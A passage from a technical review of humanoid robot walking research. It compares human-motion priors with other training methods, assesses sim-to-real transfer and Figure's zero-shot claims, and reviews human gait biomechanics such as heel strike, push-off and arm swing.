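Lin, Wang and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *GaitSpan* (July 2026). They froze a policy that could already walk, then trained a new network to combine the policy's movements at several rhythms and add corrections. A reward based on a springy leg encouraged longer strides at higher speeds. The robot progressed from walking to running without human recordings. As a baseline, they trained a G1 with an adversarial prior from human motion.

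In simulation, the baseline had more human-like posture and limb coordination. But it kept nearly the same running pattern at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second, with both feet leaving the ground even at 0.5. It also followed speed commands less accurately and used more energy over most of the range, though the two methods were similar at the highest speeds. Lin and colleagues concluded that the most human-like movement is not necessarily the most effective for a robot.

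That conclusion is fair as a warning, but the two policies differed in more than the human reference. They also had different structures and rewards, and one of them could already walk at the start. A prior may also produce running at walking speed because of unsuitable clips or poor tuning. The real-robot runs demonstrated only the new method, so there is no hardware comparison with the human-trained baseline.

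In September, Olkin and colleagues tried to improve the reference instead of weakening the robot's imitation of it. Every 0.24 seconds, their generator uses images from two depth cameras to plan the next 1.24 seconds of whole-body motion. A separate policy tracks the plan. After training both on retargeted human motion, they kept the tracking policy fixed and used reinforcement learning to improve the generator. They rewarded plans that fitted the terrain, kept to the requested speed and got the robot to its goal.

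In simulation, success at crossing terrain rose by up to 25 percentage points. The generator also became much better at choosing a suitable skill, such as a jump for a box or a climbing gait for stairs. On one staircase course, the share of runs with every choice correct rose from zero to about 80 percent, as judged by a person who labelled shuffled recordings without knowing which version produced them. A real G1 then walked, ran, jumped onto boxes and climbed six staircases, but the team reported no failure rates for these demonstrations. The results show that a human-based reference can be adapted to a task after the initial training, but the team never trained a version without human motion, so they did not test whether the robot needed such a reference.

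*Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) examined what happens when part of the reference is missing. Its robot learned from several kinds of reference, including a standing pose and steps generated from a model. Without the model-based steps, it took rapid, ineffective steps and failed to lift its legs properly. Without the standing pose, it almost jumped as it started to walk. The team found that rewards alone could not make up for the missing references. But the steps that mattered most came from a model, so the experiment is stronger evidence for using some reference than for using a human one.

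### The same robot with and without a human prior

Choi and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of human motion. They trained the G1 with and without an adversarial prior, keeping the network, simulator and other rewards the same. They then repeated the comparison with a training method that saves energy without human data. Early in training, they tilted gravity by up to five degrees so that the robot walked as if downhill, and added rewards that encouraged it to use gravity to move. They removed the tilt and these rewards well before training ended.

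The table gives energy use as cost of transport, which is the mechanical work at the joints divided by the robot's weight and the distance travelled. Lower is better. The simulation results are for commands to walk forward, averaged over three training runs per method, and the energy figures are compared at equal walking speeds. A run counts as stuck if the robot fails to make progress.

| Training method | Energy cost, simulation | Speed error, simulation (m/s) | Stuck runs, simulation | Energy cost, real robot |
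|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reward | 0.564 | 0.110 | 0.02% | 0.581 |
| Human prior | 0.498 | 0.256 | 15.95% | 0.521 |
| Tilted gravity | 0.543 | 0.118 | 0.07% | 0.555 |
| Both | 0.459 | 0.244 | 4.60% | 0.436 |

On its own, the human prior reduced energy use by about 12 percent but more than doubled the speed error. Robots with the prior averaged 0.86 to 1.00 metres per second, versus about 1.23 without it. Choi and colleagues attribute the larger error and the stuck runs to slower acceleration with the prior. Robots without it reached the requested speed sooner but overshot.

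The stuck rate with the prior alone averaged 16 percent, but this is a rough estimate because the standard deviation across the three training runs was 11 percentage points. The energy figure leaves out runs in which the robot barely moved, which makes a method that often gets stuck look more efficient than it is.

The change in gait was much more consistent. In photographs, the real robot walked with bent knees when trained without the prior, but stood more upright and swung its arms more naturally when trained with it. Measurements from the simulator support part of this visual impression, though they don't show whether people would find the gait natural. With the prior, the ankle delivered a burst of power about 60 percent of the way through the gait cycle, shortly before toe-off, and no comparable push-off appeared without it. The work in this push rose from 0.0045 joules per kilogram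 per stride without the prior to 0.034 with it.

The knees also went from adding energy over a full stride to absorbing it, and their share of the leg's positive work fell from 31 to 17 percent, close to the 14 to 17 percent measured in people. The ankle's share doubled, but only to 11 percent, far below the 40 to 50 percent measured in people. Part of this gap comes from how energy returned by tendons is counted in the human figures. The hips still did most of the work. The reward for human-looking poses gave the robot a recognisable push-off, but did not make it walk like a person mechanically.

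Tilted gravity, by contrast, saved about 4 percent of the energy with little change in speed error, but the resulting gait was hard to tell apart from the ordinary one by eye. In a separate study of forward walking and running, with five training runs per method, tilted gravity saved between 7 and 15 percent of the energy. A robot can therefore become more efficient without looking more human, and a natural-looking walk is not in itself evidence that the robot is walking as efficiently as it could.

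The energy result seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, whose robot trained on human motion used more energy at most speeds. The difference may be due to the recordings. Choi and colleagues used only walking clips and their robot walked, while Lin and colleagues' robot ran even when told to go slowly. If so, the effect of human data depends heavily on whether the clips suit the speeds the robot will work at.

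On the real G1, the human prior reduced the mechanical work of walking forward by about 10 percent on its own, and by 21 percent when added to tilted gravity. The simulation also showed reductions, but the real-robot figures rest on one trained policy per method and two to six passes in each direction of travel. They cover only steady walking, because the researchers cut out the start of each pass. They also leave out heat lost in the motors. A motor that holds up a bent knee draws current even when the joint is still, so a more upright posture could save more energy than these figures show.

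Combining the two methods cut the stuck rate from 16 percent to under 5 percent, so careful training can recover some of the performance lost to imitation. But the speed error hardly improved and was still more than twice the error with the basic reward. If Figure's controller had a similar weakness, it would appear when an operator commanded the robot to speed up or change direction, but not in footage of steady walking.

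## Tests of transfer from simulation to real robots

A policy that walks well in simulation can fall over on a real robot because the simulator only approximates the robot, a mismatch called the sim-to-real gap. Figure says it closed this gap by randomizing the simulated robots and correcting joint torque on the real ones. Other teams' experiments with similar measures make it credible that Figure's policy ran on hardware without further training. But some policies that transferred this way fell on a soft mat or walked at half the requested speed.

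### What simulators get wrong

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) list simulator errors in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. In most simulators, a motor instantly delivers exactly the commanded torque. A real motor needs time to build up current, and its gears have friction and backlash (free play). Battery voltage also drops under load, so the motor may not reach its maximum torque when the robot accelerates hardest.

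Foot contact is also difficult to simulate. A real sole deforms, and it can stick, slide or lift off within one step. Simulators usually model the sole as a few contact points, or as springs and dampers, because these are quick to calculate. They treat the limbs as rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate. Simulated sensors usually have simple random noise, whereas real sensor errors can drift with temperature and depend on how the robot is moving.

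Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns reward, including movements that work only because of these inaccuracies in the simulator. If the simulated motors respond instantly, for example, a policy can learn to catch its balance at the last moment, but on real motors the same correction arrives too late. The capture point is where the robot would have to step to stop. In the pendulum model, its distance from the foot grows by a factor of about e^(t/0.3) in t seconds, so it grows by 18 percent during a 50-millisecond delay and nearly doubles during a 200-millisecond delay.

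Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real systems, from the performance gap, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the expected total discounted reward of policy π. Engineers mainly need to shrink the performance gap, and an inaccurate simulator can be good enough if the policy tolerates its errors. The simulator should also rank policies correctly. If the policies that score best in simulation don't do best on hardware, engineers have to test every change on a real robot, and fast simulation saves them little time.

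In *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023), Singh, Xie and colleagues, a Japanese team, worked with HRP-5P, a 182-centimetre, 105-kilogram humanoid. Its motors often failed to deliver the torque that the controller requested. The team suspected that the cause was the voltage a spinning motor generates against its own supply, and trained three policies to deal with the problem in different ways.

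The first policy was trained in simulation with perfect motors. On the real robot, the feet hit each other as the swinging leg landed. The second was trained with simulated torque losses and looked robust in simulation, but the robot's feet still collided on hardware. The third was trained with the same losses and also received the measured motor current as an input. With this policy, the robot walked for several metres, turned, and crossed obstacles up to 2 centimetres high. The team did not report how many times it ran each policy. Even so, the second test shows that a policy can look robust in a simulation that includes torque losses and then fail on the real robot.

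### Training on many slightly different robots

Domain randomization deals with the gap by training one policy on many versions of the robot. Let ξ stand for a list of physical properties, such as masses, friction and motor strength, and let J(π, ξ) be the reward that policy π can expect on a robot with those properties. Ordinary training maximises J for a single ξ. Domain randomization instead maximises the average over a distribution p(ξ) that the engineers choose:

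maximise over π: E over ξ ~ p(ξ) of J(π, ξ)

In practice, the simulator draws a separate ξ for each robot, usually at the start of every attempt, and the learning algorithm averages over thousands of these draws.

The range of motor strengths simulated in training affects the gait, as an invented example shows. Suppose a precise gait earns a reward of 1.0 on robots whose motors deliver at least 85 percent of their rated torque, but makes weaker robots fall, earning nothing. A cautious gait earns 0.8 at any strength. If the engineers vary motor strength from 90 to 100 percent, training favours the precise gait, which then makes a real robot at 80 percent fall. If they vary it from 70 to 100 percent, the precise gait averages 0.5, so training favours the cautious one. The cautious gait works on the weak robot, but strong robots walk less well than they could.

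An average can also hide rare failures. A gait that scores 1.0 on 95 percent of robots and 0 on the rest averages 0.95, which beats a gait that scores 0.9 on every robot. A company with a large fleet might well prefer the second gait.

Wu and colleagues published the ranges they used to train their two-legged robot to walk:

| Property | Range during training |
|---|---|
| Motor strength | 0.7 to 1.0 times nominal |
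| Ground friction coefficient | 0.2 to 1.5 |
| Body mass | 2 kg lighter to 5 kg heavier |
| Centre of mass | Up to 10 cm off in each direction |
| Inertia of each limb segment | 0.5 to 1.8 times nominal |
| Stiffness and damping of joint control | 0.8 to 1.2 times nominal |
| Delay before an action takes effect | 5 to 10 time steps |

The minimum delay started at 2 steps and rose to 5 during training, so the policy first learned to walk with a more responsive robot. Wu and colleagues do not give the length of a delay step in milliseconds, but their simulator used 5-millisecond steps. *Push the Limit* (2026), which trained a full-scale humanoid to sprint, counts delay in simulation steps of the same length, so Wu and colleagues' delay was probably 25 to 50 milliseconds.

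A policy can adjust to the particular robot it controls. Wu and colleagues' policy received its last 21 observations, about 0.4 seconds of movement, from which it could detect how that robot was responding. Such a history doesn't always help. Singh and colleagues found that on HRP-5P, a policy given three earlier observations swayed more and more as it walked, while one given only the current observation did not. They had randomized the simulated robot over a fairly narrow range, which may have left few differences for a history to reveal.

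Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) at Seoul National University measured how much choosing the wrong range harms performance. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, they trained policies for TOCABI, a humanoid that is 180 centimetres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms.

| Range | Variation in link mass | Variation in motor torque | Maximum delay | Forward speed error (m/s) |
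|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ±20% | ±10% | 5 ms | 0.35 |
| Middle | ±40% | ±20% | 10 ms | 0.20 |
| Wide | ±60% | ±30% | 15 ms | 0.27 |

Cha and colleagues attribute the wide range's larger error to cautious behaviour. The middle figure is identical to their result from a test in a second simulator, so all three errors probably come from simulation. These errors support the idea that an intermediate width is best, but they don't show that the policy trained with the narrow range would have fallen on a real robot.

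There is less hardware evidence on narrow randomization ranges. Singh and colleagues gave up on policies trained without any randomization after early prototypes swung their legs differently on the real robot and were unstable, though only slightly. A wide range also makes the task harder to learn. Seo and colleagues had trouble training with PPO, the usual learning algorithm, when they pushed their simulated humanoids every one to three seconds.

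### Correcting torque a thousand times a second

The second measure, Figure's kilohertz torque loop, runs on the real robot. In a common arrangement, a simple controller converts the policy's target angle for each joint into a torque, τ = K_p(q_target − q) − K_d·q̇, where q is the joint's angle and q̇ its speed. The torque loop then compares this command with the measured torque and adjusts the motor.

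Take a knee with a stiffness K_p of 280 newton-metres per radian, which Wu and colleagues used for walking, and a damping K_d of 10. The target is 0.2 radians ahead of the knee, which is turning at 0.6 radians per second. The commanded torque is 56 − 6 = 50 newton-metres. Suppose friction in the gears absorbs 6 of these, so a sensor on the far side of the gears reads 44. Every millisecond, the loop adds half of the remaining error to the motor's command:

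| Time (ms) | Motor command (N·m) | Measured torque (N·m) | Error (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 44.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 53.0 | 47.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 54.5 | 48.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 55.3 | 49.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 55.6 | 49.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 55.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 |

The error is almost gone after 5 milliseconds, 15 milliseconds before a policy running at 50 hertz issues its next command. Adding the whole error at once would be faster here, but if the sensor reading were one millisecond old, the torque would oscillate indefinitely. Engineers therefore have to trade speed against stability.

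A loop of this kind can correct for gear friction, a motor weaker than its specification, and differences between motors, provided the motor has torque in reserve. It can't correct for a wrong assumption about the floor. A 100-kilogram robot standing on one foot presses down with about 980 newtons, so the floor can resist a sideways push of up to about 590 newtons if the friction coefficient is 0.6, but less than 200 if it is 0.2. If the policy commands torques that push sideways with 300 newtons, the loop will deliver them accurately, but the foot will slip on the more slippery floor. The loop also can't correct for a wrong estimate of the robot's tilt or a payload that shifts its centre of mass, so domain randomization has to cover all these cases.

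The accuracy of a torque feedback loop depends partly on where the robot measures torque. HRP-5P has no torque sensors at its joints, so Singh and colleagues estimated torque from the motor current. A loop based on current alone would miss the gear friction in the example above. A fast loop can also be inaccurate. Large torque errors remained on HRP-5P even though its joint controller ran 1,000 times a second and passed its commands to a feedback loop on the current. Figure gives the rate of its loop, but not where it measures torque or how large the remaining error is.

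In the closest published parallel, *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) used a controller on each joint, running 500 times a second, to make the real motor respond like the ideal motor in the simulator. If P is the joint's response, K the strength of the feedback and ΔP the relative error in the motor model, the joint's movement deviates from the ideal by a fraction ΔP/(1 + PK). When PK is 19, a model error of 40 percent causes a deviation of only 2 percent.

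On a test bench, a single joint swung back and forth by 20 degrees. It deviated from the simulated movement by an average of 2.8 degrees with the factory controller and 0.1 degrees with the new one. A robot arm tracing a figure of eight strayed by 37 millimetres with the factory controller, 4.7 with a simple hand-tuned controller, and 1.3 with the new one. Both comparisons used five runs per controller.

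Yamamori and colleagues then trained a humanoid with 22 joints in simulation, and the real robot took stable forward steps with no further training. They didn't compare it with another controller, and they had also randomized friction and the centre of mass during training. The humanoid test therefore shows that the approach is compatible with walking, but its benefit was measured only in the bench and arm tests. Their control loop controls position and suits motors with very high gear ratios, so the benefit may differ in size on Figure 02.

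### Zero-shot tests on real humanoids

In December 2025, Seo and colleagues ran policies trained in 15 minutes directly on real Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids. The training had included delayed actions and pushes. The requested speed changed every ten seconds, and one request in five was to stand still. In a separate motion-copying test, a real G1 completed a dance lasting more than two minutes. Seo and colleagues had also varied the robot's properties in that training, which they found steadied its behaviour on hardware.

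These tests were demonstrations, without counts of attempts or falls. They are good evidence that transfer can succeed without long training, but they can't show how reliable the resulting walk is.

Cha and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison in March 2026. They first showed that changing a simulated robot's properties is mathematically equivalent to adding torque at its joints. A heavier shin, for example, moves like a normal shin with an additional torque resisting it. Ordinary randomization can therefore produce only the patterns of extra torque that the simulator's formulas allow. It leaves out effects that the simulator doesn't model, such as some kinds of gear friction.

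Their alternative generates the extra torque with a small neural network, which takes the robot's state as input and outputs up to 50 newton-metres at each joint. The network is never trained and gets new random weights at the start of each attempt, so the policy has to cope with a wide variety of strange disturbances. Half of the simulated robots had no disturbance, which allowed the policy to learn a proper gait.

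Cha and colleagues compared this method with ordinary randomization and with an earlier method that adds random forces. In one simulation, they added stiff springs to the joints, which were not part of any policy's training, and commanded a speed of 0.8 metres per second. Two of the three policies trained with ordinary randomization collapsed, and the third stood still. The random-force policies averaged 0.06 metres per second, and those trained with the new method averaged 0.36. In another test, with 2,048 runs per method, they widened the training ranges by 10 percent. The success rate fell from 94.1 to 89.5 percent with ordinary randomization and from 99.7 to 98.4 percent with the new method.

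The real TOCABI first walked on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. Policies from all three training methods transferred without further training and followed speed commands about equally well. The team then added 3 kilograms to each foot, mounted extra batteries on the body, and had the robot cross a gym mat 6 centimetres thick at 0.4 metres per second. Every policy trained with ordinary randomization fell. Some of the random-force policies failed or veered off course. All the policies trained with the new method crossed the mat.

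The test used three policies per method, and Cha and colleagues don't report how often each one attempted the mat. If the new method were no better than ordinary randomization, and three of the six policies fell, the chance that all three would be ones trained with ordinary randomization is 1 in 20. That is suggestive but not conclusive, though the simulations also favor the new method. The contrast between the two floors is more relevant to Figure. The same kind of policy that transferred in the laboratory fell every time on the mat, so a claim of zero-shot transfer is not very informative unless it includes the ground and the load.

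### Fitting the simulator to the robot

Engineers can also measure the robot and correct the simulator to match. *Physical AI* recommends replaying the same commands in simulation and on hardware to find where the responses differ. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) describes testing single motors on a bench and adding the measured friction, backlash and torque limits to the simulator.

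Such corrections can make a large difference. In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025), a real robot walked while its simulated copy, with default motor settings, gradually fell over. After the researchers fitted the motor settings, the simulated robot walked much like the real one.

*Towards bridging the gap* (2025) used about 20 seconds of joint measurements, recorded while the robot moved its legs in the air. The team used them to fit four parameters per joint and one overall delay, for a total of 49 on a robot with 12 joints. Policies trained in the fitted simulator walked on real robots without further training, even though the team had not randomized the robot's dynamics. The robots had four legs, which makes falls less likely, and measurements taken in the air contain no information about the floor. Still, the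 result shows that good measurements can replace much of the randomization.

This approach is harder to apply to a large humanoid. Singh and colleagues avoided methods that need five to ten trial runs on the real robot, because each run is risky at that size. Yamamori and colleagues note that engineers have to repeat the measurements when motors wear out or are replaced. A company could probably spend 20 seconds measuring each robot in its fleet, but training a separate policy for each one would lose the convenience of a single network. A fleet is therefore likely to need some randomization however good the measurements are.

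### Learning on the real robot

Training on hardware removes the need for an accurate simulator, but practice is slow and the robot can fall for real. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (October 2026) kept the practice short by starting from a policy trained in simulation. They put human shoes on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They froze the original policy, which had about 190,000 parameters, and trained only 5,560 new parameters that adjusted its output. These had no effect at first, so the robot began with a gait that already worked.

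The robot then practised for 30,000 steps, or ten minutes at 50 steps a second. The commands kept steering it back into an area of 3 by 2 metres. No attempt needed an emergency stop, and the robot suffered no damage. The team then told it to walk backwards at 0.30 metres per second:

| Policy and feet | Speed reached (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Original policy, no shoes | 0.15 |
| Original policy, with shoes | 0.10 |
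| After practice on the robot, with shoes | 0.25 |

The first row matters most for zero-shot transfer. Without shoes, the robot had the body its policy had trained for, and it walked backwards without trouble, but at only half the requested speed. A viewer would have had to know the command to notice the error. Tsuruhara and colleagues suggest that practice on the robot corrected part of this shortfall as well as the effect of the shoes. They can't separate the two because they never let the robot practise without shoes.

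The hardware result covers one command on one robot. In simulation, the method raised average speed in flat shoes from 67 to 93.5 percent of the barefoot level. With four more unusual kinds of footwear, including skates, it cut the fall rate from 55 to 6 percent. But Tsuruhara and colleagues consider the method impractical on hardware when falls are frequent, because a person has to set the robot upright each time. That limit would be more serious for a full-size humanoid, which falls from a greater height.

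*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) uses a limited batch of data from the real robot to adjust a learned model of how it moves, then continues training the policy inside that model rather than on the robot. The method is meant for heavy payloads and badly worn or damaged hardware, which a fixed range of randomization may not cover.

These approaches work well together. Zero-shot transfer gives a company one policy for all its robots, and measurements of a few robots can narrow the range of variation the policy must tolerate. Practice on hardware is most useful afterwards, for a lasting change such as new feet or a permanent load.

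### How credible Figure's zero-shot claim is

The basic claim is credible because TOCABI and HRP-5P, which each weigh 100 kilograms or more and have gears that make torque hard to control, both walked with policies trained only in simulation. Figure's two measures deal with different errors, so it makes sense to use them together. But none of these studies tested a humanoid with and without each measure, so they can't show how much either one contributed to Figure's result.

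"Zero-shot" describes only the final policy, and engineers may still have used data from real robots to develop it. Singh and colleagues chose their range of simulated torque losses by comparing the simulator with records from HRP-5P, and their policy still needed no training on hardware. Figure may likewise have learned from hardware in earlier rounds of training. That would be normal practice, but it would mean the method took more work than "zero-shot" suggests.

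Figure's claims of robustness to friction and pushes need more support. TOCABI's ordinary policies would have looked just as successful in a video filmed on the laboratory floor without the mat. The video of ten robots has the same limitation, and without a stated speed command, viewers also can't tell whether the robots fall short of the commanded speed, as the Go2 did.

The weakest claim is that the method can scale across the fleet "without any additional engineering effort". A torque loop can compensate for gradual gear wear, and randomization can cover moderate differences between robots, but neither will necessarily handle a heavy load, a damaged joint or a new foot design. Figure could test the claim by running the same policy on its newest and most worn robots, with and without a load, and publishing the speed errors and falls on each floor.

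## Studies of human walkers and of people watching robots

A robot's walk could be called natural if it closely matches measured human motion, uses little energy, or looks natural to the people watching. A robot can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others. Figure published no results for any of them, so the evidence on heel strike, toe-off and arm swing comes from other robots and from people walking in laboratories.

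### Matching human motion

Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits*, compared a Unitree G1 with 22 adults at 28 speeds, from 0.5 to 1.85 metres per second. The robot ran Unitree's own controller, which combines reinforcement learning with imitation, as Figure's does. For each joint, the researchers plotted angle, torque and power over the gait cycle and calculated the correlation between the robot's curves and the human ones. A correlation of 1 means that two curves have the same shape.

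The robot's hip and knee angles usually correlated with human ones above 0.8, but torque and power matched less consistently. At low speeds, the robot's ankle showed little or none of the peak that appears in human walking. An overall score, which gave angles the most weight, rose from 0.43 at 0.5 metres per second to 0.59 at 1.5. The robot's knees did much more positive work than human knees, and its ankles did much less. Its left and right legs also did unequal amounts of work. At the lowest speed, its work asymmetry index was 3.37, compared with 0.31 for people.

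The high scores for hip and knee angles are weaker evidence than they seem, because correlation ignores the size of a movement and any constant offset. A knee that stayed 20 degrees too bent throughout the cycle could still score 1. The team also had no motion capture or pressure sensors for the robot and timed its steps from sudden changes in ankle angle, so it couldn't tell whether the heel landed first. The results for slow walking are more relevant to a working robot, which will often have to move slowly around people and shelves. Feng and colleagues warn that testing only at medium or fast speeds may make a humanoid's gait look more human than it is.

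### Cost of transport

Engineers use the cost of transport, energy divided by weight times distance, to compare different walkers:

cost of transport = E/(mgd) = P/(mgv)

Here E is the energy used, m the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, d the distance, P the average power and v the speed. The result has no units.

In May 2011, Cornell University's Ranger robot walked 40.5 miles on one battery charge, taking 186,076 steps in just under 31 hours, according to *Robot walks a 40.5-mile ultramarathon without recharge (w/ video)* (2011). Ranger weighed 22 pounds (about 98 newtons), walked at 1.3 miles per hour (0.58 metres per second) and used 16 watts for its motors and electronics. Its cost of transport, which is power divided by weight times speed, was therefore 16/(98 × 0.58), or about 0.28. Andy Ruina, who led the project, put a typical person at about 0.2 and most robots of the time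 at 1.5 or more.

Ranger did not look human. It had an inner and an outer set of legs and could not stand upright when still. It saved energy by letting its legs swing as freely as possible and catching itself at each step. The team credited better control for the improvement since the previous summer, when its cost of transport had been 0.49. A robot can therefore walk efficiently without looking human, although Ranger shared some mechanics of human walking, such as freely swinging legs and ankles that extend.

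Values for current humanoids are harder to compare. The survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) puts them above 0.7. Choi and colleagues measured 0.44 to 0.58 on a real G1 walking forward, but they counted only mechanical work at the joints, whereas Ranger's value includes all the energy its battery supplied. At the G1's weight and a speed of 1.2 metres per second, every 100 watts of motor heat or computing would add about 0.25. The G1's value could therefore exceed 0.7 if it included all the energy from the battery.

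Training can greatly change how much energy a robot uses, even when the hardware stays the same. *ECO* (2026) describes a method that sets an explicit limit on energy use instead of adding a penalty to the reward. On BRUCE, a real humanoid, ordinary reinforcement learning used about 2.3 times as much motor power as this method, and a model-based controller used about 6 times as much. The exact ratios are uncertain because the researchers compared one run per method, chosen from several experiments to have similar speeds.

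### What heel strike saves

In *Heel-strike mechanics reveal evolutionary trade-offs in hominin bipedalism*, Holowka, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) measured the value of landing on the heel. They asked 11 people to walk on a treadmill both normally and by landing first on the outer front part of the foot, then lowering the heel. The team estimated the energy they used from the oxygen and carbon dioxide in their breath, and subtracted the energy used for standing still.

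Walking heel-first used 2.59 joules per kilogram per metre, and landing on the front of the foot used 3.46, about 34 percent more. The statistical model gave a range of 26 to 41 percent for the increase. Dividing by gravitational acceleration gives costs of transport of 0.26 and 0.35, so the usual human figure of 0.2 is only a rough benchmark.

When the heel lands first, the point of pressure starts at the back of the foot and travels forward while both feet are on the ground, which makes the leg act as if it were longer. Usherwood, Channon and colleagues (2012), in *The human foot and heel–sole–toe walking strategy*, propose that the stiff human foot, with its heel behind the ankle and toes in front, also lets the body vault over the leg without much muscle force. They found that people keep the same general pattern of force on the ground when they walk on tiptoe, so this kind of walking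 doesn't require heel strike, though it takes less energy with it.

The participants had practised the unfamiliar walk for as little as ten minutes, so inexperience may explain some of the extra energy they used. Heel strike also has a drawback, because the peak force at landing was about 2.7 to 3.1 times as high as when the front of the foot landed first.

### What push-off saves

Push-off is the work the ankle does just before toe-off. A robot can have a visible toe-off with very little push-off, so video is a poor guide to whether the robot gets the mechanical benefit.

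That benefit comes from the change of direction between steps. In the simplest model, the body moves at speed v in an arc over one stiff leg, and the legs form an angle of 2α when the next foot lands. The new leg stops any motion along its length. Without a push-off, the landing removes ½mv²·sin²(2α) of energy. If the back leg pushes just before the landing, it turns the motion halfway towards the next arc, and the loss falls to ½mv²·tan²α. For a 70-kilogram person walking at 1.25 metres per second with legs 40 degrees apart, the loss falls from about 23 joules per step to 7. The push-off has to supply those 7 joules, but without it the person would have to replace all 23 another way.

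Collins and Kuo (2010), in *Recycling Energy to Restore Impaired Ankle Function during Human Walking*, tested this idea with 11 young men. Each wore a rigid boot that immobilised one ankle, with an artificial foot attached underneath. One artificial foot was a conventional prosthesis, and the other stored energy in a spring as the heel landed and released it at push-off.

| Condition | Average power of ankle push-off (W) | Increase in net energy use |
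|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 17.7 | – |
| Fixed ankle, conventional foot | 9.8 | 23% |
| Fixed ankle, energy-recycling foot | 18.9 | 14% |

Comparing the two artificial feet best isolates the effect of push-off, because both weighed the same and the men wore the same boot. Restoring the push cut the extra energy the men used to walk by about two-fifths. The rest may have come from the boot's weight, or from the spring releasing its energy slightly late.

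The explanation is less certain than the saving. Losses when the other leg landed were 17 percent greater with the conventional foot, as the model predicts. But *Choosing appropriate prosthetic ankle work to reduce the metabolic cost of individuals* notes that more recent experiments with a similar device did not find that a stronger push reduced these losses. Collins and Kuo also acknowledge that people can sometimes walk without push-off and use no extra energy.

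### What arm swing saves

Without arm swing to offset the twist from the legs, the feet have to resist more of it by pushing against the ground. De Graaf, Hubert and colleagues measured these effects in 12 people walking on a treadmill at 1.25 metres per second, and got usable energy data from nine of them (*Influence of arm swing on cost of transport during walking*, 2019). The table gives changes from normal walking.

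| Arm movement | Angular momentum about the vertical axis | Twisting moment at the ground | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each arm swings with the leg on its own side | +88% | +54% | +15.3% |
| Arms restrained | +54% | +21% | +3.9% |
| Arms held still by the walker | +57% | +16% | +3.9% |
| Most exaggerated normal swing | −8% | −26% | +17.5% |

Only the 15.3 and 17.5 percent increases in energy use were statistically significant. Stopping the arms raised the body's angular momentum by more than half but hardly changed energy use. Exaggerated swinging reduced the twist at the ground but used more energy, probably because the shoulder muscles worked harder to lift the arms.

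Other estimates of the energy saved by arm swing vary. An earlier experiment that de Graaf and colleagues cite found that energy cost rose 7 percent with bound arms and 12 percent with arms held still. *Control and function of arm swing in human walking and running* (2009) found no effect on energy cost when 10 adults folded their arms across their chests. Arm swing is therefore the least certain source of savings among the features Figure named, though it may still matter for stability or appearance.

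### Whether the savings carry over to robots

Some of the mechanisms depend on geometry and momentum, so they should work for a robot too. The landing loss in the simple model depends on mass, speed and the angle between the legs, whatever drives them. Swinging legs also twist a robot's trunk. In *Walking control of humanoid robots based on improved footstep planner*, a simulated humanoid that moved its waist but not its arms could not keep walking at higher speeds because its angular momentum grew too quickly. The researchers added arm swing to offset that momentum.

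Other savings depend on muscle and tendon. *Ultrasound imaging links soleus muscle neuromechanics and energetics during human walking* compares the human calf to a catapult. For about the first 40 percent of a stride, the calf muscle produces force at a nearly constant length while the Achilles tendon stretches. The tendon then recoils and supplies a burst of power at push-off. In an ankle with stiff gears, the motor has to produce the whole burst itself, so it must be more powerful or bear a higher peak load. Feng and colleagues suggest that the G1's reliance on its knees may be a way to stay stable and keep to the requested speed without high ankle power. If so, the G1's weak push-off may suit it better than a human push-off would.

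People's soft heel pads and large leg joints absorb the impact of heel strike, while a rigid robot foot passes more of it on to the gears. Holowka and colleagues doubt that even chimpanzees would save as much energy as people by landing on their heels, because their bodies are less adapted to it. The saving is even harder to predict for a robot with no muscles. Swinging the arms may also take a robot more energy than it takes a person. Human arms swing largely passively, but a shoulder with a high gear ratio resists being swung, so the motor has to drive it. A robot carrying a box can't swing its arms normally.

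The most direct evidence from a robot comes from Choi and colleagues, who compared the G1 with and without a human motion prior. On hardware, the prior reduced mechanical work by about 10 percent walking forward, 19 percent backward and 17 percent sideways, even though the human clips contained only forward walking. Most of the reduction is therefore unlikely to have come from details of a forward step, such as heel strike. The more upright posture is a more likely cause, since it could help in every direction.

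These percentages are also uncertain because the team couldn't measure the distance walked directly and had to reconstruct it from joint angles and motion sensors. In simulation, this method's estimates were between 91 and 100 percent of the true distance, depending on the policy and direction. If the estimate was 91 percent of the true distance for one policy and 100 percent for another, that alone would create a difference of about 10 percent. The forward saving on hardware could therefore be an artefact, although the simulations, where the distance was known, also showed a saving.

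A human-like walk may help a robot in places built for people even if it saves no energy. Figure argues that a humanoid is one general machine for many human tasks. Stair heights and door widths suit human bodies, and a robot that can straighten its legs can reach and step higher than one that always crouches. But these advantages come from the robot's proportions and range of motion rather than from how it walks. A robot that shuffles can still fit through a doorway, and swinging arms take up extra room in a narrow aisle.

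Feng and colleagues write that an unnatural gait can intimidate people, make annoying noise and wear out the feet, whereas a fluid one extends battery life and improves acceptance. Their experiment did not test any of these claims, and testing the one about acceptance would require studies of viewers. The claim about wear is also hard to reconcile with Holowka's results, since heel strike is part of a natural human gait and produces much higher impact forces.

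### How viewers judge movement

None of the controlled viewer studies described here tested Figure's robot. Popular Science connected the new walk to research suggesting that people respond better to robots that look more human and can hold a conversation, but those qualities are different from gait.

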